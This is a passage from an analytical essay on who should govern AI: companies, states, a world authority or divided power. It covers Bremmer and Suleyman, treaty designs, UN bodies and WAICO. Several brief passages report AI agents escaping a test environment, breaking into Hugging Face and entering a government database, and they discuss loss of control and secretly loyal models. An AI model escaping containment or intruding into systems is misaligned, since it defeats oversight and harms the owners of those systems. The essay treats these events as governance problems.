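Some of Drezner's evidence now looks weak. He took Meta's falling share price and layoffs in 2022 as a sign that corporate power is fleeting, yet Meta is now among the biggest investors in AI. His point about dependence has held up better. He and Walt show that a determined government can override a company that needs its market, money or permission. They show less about the many governments that have nothing a company badly needs. A small country that runs its ministries on American cloud services can pass whatever laws it likes, but it may not be able to do without the supplier.

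### Why AI would outrun governments

Bremmer wrote the second essay, *The AI Power Paradox*, with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 ran another AI company, Inflection AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that several features of AI would each strain ordinary regulation, and that together they defeat it.

AI is hard to govern partly because it advances much faster than laws do. OpenAI's first large language model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and its fourth, in 2023, probably had more than a trillion. The computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. The European Union, by contrast, took a decade or more to regulate online platforms, and its AI Act would not apply in full until 2026 at the earliest. Bremmer and Suleyman also expected AI to start improving itself, which would widen the gap. The paradox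 in their title is that AI creates problems for governments and, as it advances, makes those problems harder to solve.

AI also spreads easily. Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its release in March 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size that anyone could download for free. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore thought export controls on chips could do little to contain a trained model.

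Nearly all AI is dual-use. A system that drives cars can drive tanks, and one that diagnoses diseases might help create a new one. Governments therefore can't ban a military version and leave the civilian one alone. Bremmer rejects nuclear arms control as a model mainly because private companies own AI. Governments controlled the warheads they negotiated over, whereas AI belongs to companies that understand it better than governments do.

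Bremmer and Suleyman therefore predicted that, outside China, AI was "more likely to undermine state power than to bolster it". They argued that a handful of companies decided what models could do, who could use them and where, and that only those companies understood most of what they were building. Smaller open-source developers might overtake them, but that would spread the technology even further beyond governments' control. China might be an exception because it had tied its technology companies closely to the state. The forecast covers only control over AI. In the same essay, they expected AI to strengthen any government that used it to monitor and manage its own population.

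They also predicted that for "at least the next few years" a few private businesses would largely determine AI's course, regardless of what officials in Brussels or Washington did. They have been right about who builds the models but less accurate about Washington's irrelevance, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. That episode does fit another of their forecasts, that most countries' access to frontier AI would depend on their relations with a few rich companies and states.

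Bremmer and Suleyman's comparison between China and the West also raised a problem that they only partly acknowledged. If Western governments could not control AI, they had little reason to race China for it as a national asset. Yet Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that governments on both sides saw AI as a contest that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, and regarded a pause as unilateral disarmament. They thought these governments were mistaken about how much control states had, but they still had to design rules for governments that held this view.

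### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman call their remedy "technoprudentialism". The name comes from macroprudential policy, in which bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board look for dangers to the whole financial system without trying to stop banks from lending. A technoprudential system would similarly look for risks that AI poses to global stability and reduce them without choking off innovation.

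Five principles guide the design, including precaution and agility. Precaution means that authorities should act before a harm occurs, since some harms may be impossible to reverse, and that developers should have to show that their systems are safe above some reasonable threshold. Agility means that the rules should change as the models do. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (IMF, 2023), a shorter version of the argument, warns that a rule passed today may be irrelevant within months.

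It should also be **inclusive**, the most unusual of the five. Technology companies would attend international summits and sign the agreements alongside governments. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies lack sovereignty in the traditional sense and do not speak for citizens, so they should not have the rights of states. But they think rules that leave out the people who control the technology will fail. They also argue that earlier regulation went wrong because governments gave companies great freedom and then reacted harshly when the companies abused it, and that companies that had helped write the rules would need less policing. Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups would also have seats.

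The fourth principle is that the system should be **impermeable**. Its rules have to cover the whole world and every stage of production, from chips to final use, and it should be easy to join and hard to leave. A climate agreement does some good even if a few countries stay out, because each country's emissions cuts add up, but a single dangerous AI model from the worst-governed country or company could harm everyone. The last principle is that the system should be **targeted**. Some risks are best handled where companies collect data and others where manufacturers sell chips, and voluntary guidance may be enough for the milder ones. Regulators would need a constantly updated list of AI's possible effects and direct access to the most important models.

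Bremmer and Suleyman propose at least three international regimes based on these principles. The first is a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The AI panel would report regularly on what the technology can do, assess its risks and set out possible policies, so that negotiators at least start from the same facts.

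The second regime would manage the arms race between the United States and China. It borrows from arms control, with a third party proposing and policing limits on what inspectors can find, mainly advanced chips and data centres. Bremmer and Suleyman thought the two governments might agree most easily on slowing the spread of systems that could threaten the authority of states. They share this interest against everyone else and can act on it without trusting each other's broader intentions.

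The third is a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and regulators. The new board would prepare for and respond to AI crises. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, as financial authorities do with banks whose failure could bring down others, and stop them from moving to whichever country had the weakest rules. It would also be responsible for open-weight models, and could take down an extremely dangerous one or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this means some online censorship, and suggest that Washington and Beijing might cooperate in using "interventionist cybertools" against the spread of such models.

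Suppose a developer publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The scientific panel might already have described the risk, and controls on chips might have delayed the model's training. Once the file is online, though, containing it depends on how fast the board acts. If the board takes two days to decide, thousands of people may already have copies, and an order to the original website would not remove those copies. Bremmer's own account of how easily AI spreads suggests that an impermeable system can't be achieved for models that are already public. It is more plausible for chips, which only a few suppliers make.

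The board would also need far more authority than its model, the Financial Stability Board, whose members carry out its recommendations voluntarily. Bremmer and Suleyman insist that states should "always retain final veto power over policy decisions". The veto leaves sovereignty with states, since companies get a voice and obligations but not the final say. It also makes the system easier to leave, because a government that can veto any decision can refuse one that would close a loophole in its own territory, unless other governments attach severe consequences to refusing.

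One published letter criticized the essay for ignoring existing policy work. The criticism is partly justified. Bremmer and Suleyman mention the EU's AI Act, the G7's talks on AI and the voluntary pledges that seven developers made in July 2023. But they call for "starting from scratch" and do not discuss the OECD's AI principles of 2019 or UNESCO's recommendation of 2021, which many governments had already adopted. Neither document is binding or gives companies a formal role, which could be a reason to start over. Even so, negotiators would find it easier to extend commitments that governments have already made.

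The harder objection is that companies given a role in governance would shape the rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. Suleyman ran one of the companies concerned, as the essay discloses. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) show why capture can be hard to see by distinguishing three forms of power. Instrumental power is direct influence, such as lobbying or campaign donations. Structural power comes from a company's position, for instance when its market share lets it set the agenda or officials think it is too big to fail. Discursive power shapes what people want and regard as normal. A ban on lobbying would limit only instrumental power. A regulator that relies on a company's engineers to explain a model would still see the problem largely as the company does.

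Bremmer and Suleyman warn against capture. Their best protection against it is to require regulators to employ people who understand the technology and can examine the models directly. But the case for giving companies a formal role rests partly on governments' lack of that expertise. If governments acquire it, they can still consult companies without making them parties to treaties. If they don't, the veto protects them only against proposals whose dangers they can recognise. Bremmer and Suleyman seem to have been unsure how far to go in giving companies a formal role. In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI*, the speaker calls rules written by governments alone "a road to ruin", but doesn't know whether companies would sign treaties.

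### When company and state power fuse

Bremmer's third essay, *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), opens with an example from the war in Ukraine. In February 2022, as Russian forces advanced on Kyiv, Elon Musk's company SpaceX sent Ukraine thousands of terminals for its satellite internet service, Starlink, and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a submarine drone attack on Russian naval forces. Musk refused, saying he feared a major escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

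It is stronger evidence than anything in the first one, because a private citizen refused a government at war and stopped a military operation. But it doesn't show a company defying its own state, since Bremmer describes the Pentagon as pleading, not giving an order. Ukraine was also vulnerable because it had no comparable system of its own, the same weakness that led Europe to build Galileo. Bremmer's broader claim, that Ukraine might have lost the war within days without American technology companies, is plausible but impossible to test.

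The third essay brings Bremmer closer to his critics. In 2021 he had described techno-utopians who expected to make the state obsolete. By 2025 he thought some of them wanted to capture it. Unlike the earlier online platforms, AI, aerospace and biotechnology need state backing to grow, and the rivalry with China meant that companies needed good relations with Washington. Export controls and tariffs had damaged the globalist model of Apple and Tesla, while national champions such as Microsoft and Palantir prospered. Bremmer now agreed with Drezner's 2022 argument that companies depend on the state, and added that this dependence gives them a reason to capture it.

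Bremmer's main evidence is Musk's role in the second Trump administration. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. He then led the Department of Government Efficiency, which dismissed tens of thousands of civil servants and gained access to confidential government data, while he kept his companies. Bremmer cites a Senate report that put Musk's financial gain from the arrangement at $2.37 billion, and calls the episode a "leveraged buyout" of the government. He adds that xAI, Musk's AI company, could train its models on the data, though he says there is no way to know whether it has.

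In May 2025 Bremmer already allowed that the alliance might not last. Musk was planning to step back, and populists such as Steve Bannon were attacking the technology billionaires as "technofeudal". But Bremmer thought the damage would outlast the alliance, because a government that had lost so much of its staff would need private companies to fill the gaps. This part of his argument does not depend on Musk. It is also the more worrying part for anyone who wants the state to take charge of AI, because a government with few experts could own an AI laboratory and still leave the decisions to the laboratory's managers.

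Bremmer judged that none of his three futures had come about. He instead described a hybrid of two digital blocs, one led by a technopolar United States, where private companies increasingly shape national policy, and the other by China, whose government completely controls its technology sector. Most rich countries would have to align with the American bloc, while many poorer ones would find China's offer more attractive. This largely resembles his 2021 scenario of a technology cold war, with two rival blocs and little room for Europe. In that scenario companies lined up behind their governments, but Bremmer now saw US policy serving the companies.

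Other scholars describe a more even mixture of state and company power. The MIT professor Alex Pentland, commenting on Walt's article in 2021, called the choice between states and technology companies a "false dichotomy", since some states were using technology for their own purposes and China could not govern so completely without it. Srivastava and Bullock expect companies and states to cooperate and compete at the same time. States want sovereignty over AI, which means controlling the companies, and sovereignty through AI, which means relying on them. For instance, India's government says it must have its own sovereign AI, while the American company Nvidia presents its chips as integral to any such project. *How technology is reshaping the world order* (Bradford, 2026) likewise describes companies as pursuing their own profits but also as central assets for governments.

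Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025) gives a reason to expect states to regain power from companies. Governments feel vulnerable because a few companies have power over chips, data centres and models. They respond by working with friendly governments and selected firms to take control of key inputs and shut others out. On this account, corporate power partly undermines itself, because the more a government depends on a company, the more reason it has to control that company.

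Bremmer argues that the American and Chinese systems are converging in how they function. Both, he says, put efficiency ahead of accountability, control ahead of consent, and scale ahead of individual rights. How effectively someone can centralize power may therefore matter more than whether that power is in public or private hands. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his summary of the essay for GZERO Media, he goes further and calls the American version "potentially even more dangerous" than China's, with fewer checks on it.

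The claim is most useful as a warning against assuming that private ownership protects liberty. It leaves out major differences between the two countries. Several American companies compete with one another, and voters can remove the officials who favour them. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026, the administration labelled it a supply chain risk and the company sued (GZERO Media, 2026). A Chinese laboratory that serves at the pleasure of Xi Jinping, as Bremmer puts it, could hardly do the same. The dispute also complicates his account of Washington, since the government was trying to force a leading AI company to obey it.

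### What Bremmer expects and what he recommends

By 2026 Bremmer was recommending things he did not expect to happen. His forecasts had become gloomier, particularly about the United States and China. At the Munich Security Conference in February, where China was largely absent from the main discussions, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI (GZERO Media, *Ian Bremmer: The US–China AI space has “Zero Trust”*, 2026). He saw no shared rules or coordination. In late September he still thought the two were heading for confrontation instead of cooperation (GZERO Media, *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, 2026).

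Bremmer's recommendations moved towards stronger international oversight. In November 2025 he told a summit in Abu Dhabi that the winners of the AI race would largely determine what society looks like, and gave this as a reason to involve the United Nations (GZERO Media, 2025). In July 2026, in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he argued that neither the technology companies nor the US government could oversee AI alone. He reasoned that rules binding only American companies would not cover many of the models people use, because many start-ups already use Chinese models, which are cheaper than American ones and increasingly competitive.

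In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman insisted on bringing companies into the rule-making and called the comparison with nuclear weapons increasingly out of date. By July 2026, Bremmer's emphasis had shifted to governments, which he said should monitor AI and warn one another of threats. He cited nuclear weapons and financial crises as problems that had forced countries to work together. The two positions are compatible, since the 2023 plan also borrowed inspections from arms control. But he had since described companies as helping to choose their own regulators, which gave him less reason to rely on their cooperation.

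He also moved toward supporting a slowdown in AI. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, along with Bill Gates, had urged the US government to slow development. In August 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Bremmer said he was "increasingly convinced that they are right". GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) also records his doubt that a slowdown will happen, because political leaders lack expertise, companies are unwilling to regulate themselves, and China shows no sign of pausing.

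Whether Bremmer's forecast is right is a separate question from whether his referee is a good idea. The lack of trust between Washington and Beijing is the best reason to want an outside party that can check what each is doing, but it is also the main reason to expect both to refuse one. There is some hope in the fact that the Cold War superpowers accepted inspections without trusting each other, although they were limiting weapons that their governments owned. Much also depends on what the referee could do about a violation. If the rule from 2023 still applies and every state keeps a final veto, the referee could publicly report what Washington and Beijing were building but could not make either stop.

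## The view that authority must sit above the state

People who hold the third position want an authority above national governments that could stop Washington or Beijing from building dangerous AI, which Bremmer's referee could not do. Their position is mainly a judgement about who should decide, although one of the theories behind it, Alexander Wendt's, is a forecast.

### Harm that crosses borders

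A country that takes a risk with AI bears only part of that risk. Suppose a government can approve a training run that is worth $1 trillion to its own economy but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $1,000 trillion, with 4% of the damage falling at home. The expected damage is $10 trillion worldwide but only $0.4 trillion at home, so a government that counts only its own people approves the run. Such a government approves whenever the gain at home exceeds *p* × *s* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, *s* is the home country's share of the loss and *L* is the worldwide loss. If it counted everyone, it would compare the worldwide gain with *p* × *L*. People in other countries, whose losses it ignores, also have no vote in its elections.

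The argument is weaker for a disaster that kills everyone, because even a selfish government has reason enough to avoid losing its whole population, if it believes the danger is real. But governments will judge the danger differently, and the most optimistic one can expose all the others to the risk. If five governments could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would build it would be about 41%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

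States already have a duty under international law not to harm their neighbours. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. But both governments had agreed to the tribunal, and it could award compensation only after the damage. A similar tribunal would be little use after an AI disaster if the government responsible denied causing it and refused to take part, or if nobody was left to compensate.

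Small harms from AI have already crossed borders. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days earlier, a UN scientific panel had published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to the United Nations' summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a local failure could spread across borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. A national regulator could also require some of the remedies it reviewed, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, without any world body.

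### From nuclear weapons to a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Bounding Power* (2007). He thinks people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains their rulers. The size of the political unit they need depends on how easily people can attack each other. Gunpowder made small feudal territories too weak to protect anyone, and larger states replaced them. In his view, nuclear missiles have made large states too weak as well, since even the strongest cannot shield its people from an attack.

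Deudney prefers a union whose members restrain one another and the centre, rather than a single world government with an army. His model is the United States between its founding and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias.

No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even without such a union, and critics can fairly credit deterrence. But deterrence works by threatening governments with retaliation, so it does little about an AI system that its own developers fail to control. Deudney's argument may therefore apply better to AI than to nuclear weapons. His remedy would be harder to apply, though, because members of a union can count missiles more easily than they can find copies of a model.

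Wendt goes further in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003). He argues that the monopoly on legitimate force, which Weber used to define the state, will eventually become global because war is becoming more destructive and because people and states keep fighting to be recognised as equals. He expects the world to move from a bare system of states through a society of states, a world society and collective security to a world state, and guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years.

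That timetable makes the theory of little help to anyone worried about AI in the next decade. AI could also undermine Wendt's argument that a world empire would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. A ruler with automated police and factories would depend much less on those subjects, and could perhaps ignore them indefinitely.

Bostrom calls the end point a "singleton", which he defined in 2006 as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to control the major features of its domain and prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be good or bad, since the definition covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI system or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

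*AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a singleton could arise without any treaty. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative. If it is right, though, refusing to create a world authority would not prevent one. The people running the first project would become that authority without the agreement of anyone outside it.

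### Designs for an international body

Proposals for international control differ most in who would own the AI, who would vote and who would enforce the decisions.

| Design | Who owns the AI | Who votes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Companies and states, as now | Member states, mostly through a smaller board | Inspectors report breaches, and the UN Security Council decides on penalties |
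| Joint laboratory, like CERN | The member states together | Each member state, equally | The members control the laboratory but have no power over outsiders |
| Joint company, like Intelsat | Member countries, in proportion to what they invest | Members, weighted by investment | The project controls its own models, and member governments would have to restrain rivals |
| Treaty against premature superintelligence | Companies and states, as now, but within limits | A coalition led by the United States and China | Member governments, using chip tracking and inspections |
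| Open Global Investment | Shareholders around the world, including foreign governments | Shareholders, within rules that the host government sets | The host government and its courts |

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that work on superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1957 the agency has promoted civilian nuclear power, and its inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot force a country to stop. The agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also exempts the arsenals of five recognised nuclear powers, all of which can veto Security Council decisions. An AI inspectorate that sent its findings to the same council would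 have least power over the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, though richer members pay more. A similar laboratory for AI could give smaller countries access to models and computing power that they could not afford alone. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available to everyone. Those rules suit particle physics, but an AI laboratory that published its most dangerous results would spread the danger it was meant to contain. If it kept those results secret, it would lose much of CERN's openness.

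Forethought prefers a commercial precedent because it expects people to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for business. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own the global satellite communications system, as proof that countries can share a technology like AGI. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with 61%. On important questions it still needed partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes, so it could block a decision but not make one alone. An AI version of this design would give a board seat to every country with more than 1% of the investment, and votes would again be proportional to equity.

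Intelsat worked partly because the United States needed foreign partners, since a satellite link requires a ground station at both ends. The leader in AI needs other countries less, although the Netherlands and Taiwan could bargain with the chipmaking machines and chips that only they supply. The main rival, the Soviet Union, stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite systems did no great harm, but two rival AGI projects would bring back the race that the joint project was supposed to end. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the group describes as closer to work in progress, weighs the drawbacks of leaving China out against the danger of stalemate in a UN-led project.

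The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, would rather stop development than share it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a now long-outdated model that OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

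The coalition would enforce the ceiling by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to operate in a facility that inspectors can monitor. By a rough calculation, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at about 40% of peak speed would take around five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is why the threshold is so low.

Better algorithms would undermine a fixed ceiling. If each year they tripled what an operation could achieve, the same 10²⁴ operations would do 27 times as much after three years. The agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This ban is the least enforceable part of the agreement, because research ideas, unlike the chips that inspectors count, can arise anywhere. Scher (2025) acknowledges in a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the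 Development of Superintelligence?*, that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous AI work.

Bostrom's own recent proposal is much less drastic. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules, the companies would strengthen their corporate governance, and all sides would try to reduce the risk that a government seizes the shares. Countries could add international agreements where useful. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He offers it for comparison and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

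Open Global Investment's main advantage is that it relies on property rights that investors and courts already understand. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom thinks this makes it more robust than a newly designed institution. Foreign shareholders would also profit from a company's success, which gives them less reason to sabotage it. But the arrangement spreads wealth more than control. A Kenyan pension fund with shares in an American laboratory would receive dividends, yet it could not stop a dangerous training run, and Washington could still cut Kenya off from the laboratory's AI. People too poor to buy shares would get nothing directly. Because the host government keeps the final say, the arrangement doesn't answer the cross-border harm argument unless countries add a strong treaty.

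### What exists at the end of 2026

No existing international body can stop a country from training an AI model. In August 2025, a single General Assembly resolution created the United Nations' two permanent bodies for AI. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence and reports every year. The United Nations chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026), and they serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. Like the climate panel that Bremmer and Suleyman took as their model, the panel has to stay independent while keeping governments' trust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes that balance as fragile.

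The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after more than 1,500 written submissions, and later sessions will rotate between Geneva and New York. Neither body can write binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, observes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

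Governments are paying far more attention to AI. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, and so falls within the council's responsibility for peace and security. If the council accepted that argument, it could in principle issue binding orders about AI, as it can about other threats to peace, though any of its five permanent members could veto them.

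On 25 November a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks had begun, so the vote does not show that 57 countries oppose any UN role. But if a text this mild divides the Assembly, a treaty with inspectors would be much harder to agree on. António Guterres, who made AI a priority as secretary-general, is also leaving after a decade, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, regard the choice of his successor as critical.

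Outside the UN, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, does create legal obligations, but only for states that ratify it, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). By Magliveras's count, no state had ratified it by August 2026. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not create an authority over the training of frontier AI models.

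China has sponsored the most ambitious new organisation, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members a few weeks later: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives the total as 38 by November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the *Beijing Daily* (2026). China was the first member to ratify the agreement, which takes effect after three ratifications.

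WAICO can make decisions over some members' objections. Magliveras describes a council that aims for consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. But WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, train people, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. They do not include inspecting laboratories or halting training. Members can also leave with a year's notice.

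WAICO is therefore not an authority above the state, and China does not present it as one. SESEC notes that WAICO explicitly respects national sovereignty. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO may serve China mainly by gathering support for its positions at the UN and opening markets for Chinese AI. She adds that users everywhere would benefit if WAICO encouraged better safety testing of Chinese open-weight models, since studies have found some of them easier to misuse than Western ones.

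### Could anyone restrain a world authority?

Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of states to end war, but he warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". People under a bad government today can sometimes flee abroad, and a government that ruins its country falls behind its rivals. A world tyranny would have no rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. AI could also make it last, because its rulers would no longer depend on large numbers of soldiers and informers who might turn against them.

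Supporters can reply that an AI authority needs only a narrow mandate, because it can police large training runs without collecting taxes or running schools. The MIRI plan also leaves the use of force with member governments, so no new organisation would command an army.

A narrow mandate may widen over time. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to lower the ceiling and look for smaller clusters, until they were searching offices and homes as well as data centres. The research ban already requires someone to watch what scientists write and share. An authority that stopped at data centres would be safer for liberty, but it would gradually lose its ability to prevent superintelligence.

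*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) examines a world agency that would be the main controller of AGI, and finds plausible benefits alongside "immense challenges". Capture of such an agency would be more dangerous, because whoever captured it would gain the models as well as the right to regulate them. An inspectorate without models of its own would be less worth capturing. Designers could make abuse harder still by giving inspections, judgements and penalties to separate bodies, though this would slow action in an emergency.

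### Why great powers resist

Great powers would give up the most to an authority above the state, and they are the most able to refuse it. At the Security Council meeting in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China speaks more warmly of the UN, but sovereignty is central to its own organisation. Neither government has offered to let an outside body overrule it on AI.

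Past agreements show that large states sometimes accept binding decisions but can later withdraw their consent. From 1995 the United States accepted rulings on trade disputes from the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. It later blocked the appointment of new judges while remaining a member of the organisation, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear a case. An AI authority that needed its members' agreement for money or staff would be vulnerable in the same way.

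Negotiations could also take too long. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, cites arms control as a precedent and notes that the START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Nine years before the end of 2026, the most capable language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. A serious accident could shorten the talks. Washington and Beijing have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, but warning each other of an accident is much easier than accepting orders from a third party, so the deal is weak evidence that they would agree to a world authority.

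### Whose votes would count

If governments created a world authority, they would have to decide how to divide the votes. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after the WAICO signing, that every nation needs a seat at the table. But giving each nation one vote would represent people very unequally. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The least populous two-thirds of member states hold about 8% of the world's population. Many governments have also never won a free election, so their diplomats may not speak for the people who would bear the risk.

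Every alternative favours someone. Votes by population would give China and India together about 35% of the total. Votes by investment, as in Intelsat, would favour rich countries, including those whose companies create the risk. Many of the people the cross-border harm argument is meant to protect would have almost no say. Most European Union laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. On a world scale, that rule would mean China and India together almost had a veto. The United States would need many allies to block a decision, and would probably not join on those terms.

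A vote also does little for a country that cannot afford to prepare for the meeting. Zambia, which belongs to WAICO, abstained in the UN's November vote because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

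## The view that power over AI should stay divided

People who hold the fourth position distrust any single controller of advanced AI, so a fairer way of dividing votes would not satisfy them. A company, a government or a world agency can make a terrible mistake or fall into the wrong hands, and these people want someone else to be strong enough to resist when that happens. Besides this judgement about who should have power, some of them predict that AI will spread whatever governments do to confine it.

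### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the kind of merger Aschenbrenner expects. It leans towards keeping several projects but calls the question very unclear.

Merging the Western labs into one project would end the race between them, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for flaws in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

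A merger could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips would speed up its research, and a larger lead would give it more time to pause before building something dangerous. But China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than separate labs. Its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, even with a large lead, if the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China.

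A merger's effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems for thieves to break into and more government help in defending them, but China would try harder, and sooner, to steal its weights. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

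Forethought worries most about concentration of power. Competing companies have to keep selling good models, which gives their customers access to what AI can do, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. With no rival experts watching, its staff could more easily make a model secretly loyal to themselves. A president could also work more closely with one lab than with five. The government could require the project to share its models with many companies and forbid it to lobby, but a later government could drop those rules more easily than it could end competition.

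Forethought also doubts that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earned $3 trillion and cost $1 trillion to develop, two companies could each develop it, split the revenue, and still make a profit of $500 billion apiece. A government could keep the leader from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

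The case for several projects is weakest on accidents. The unilateralist's curse applies to companies as well as governments, and each extra project adds another chance that someone will build a system nobody can control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) below 10%, but accepts that a high enough risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. As compromises, it suggests that a central project could train and test the basic models while private companies adapt and sell them, or that several projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both options would still make one body the gatekeeper, though with a narrower role than a single project would have.

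### Defensive acceleration

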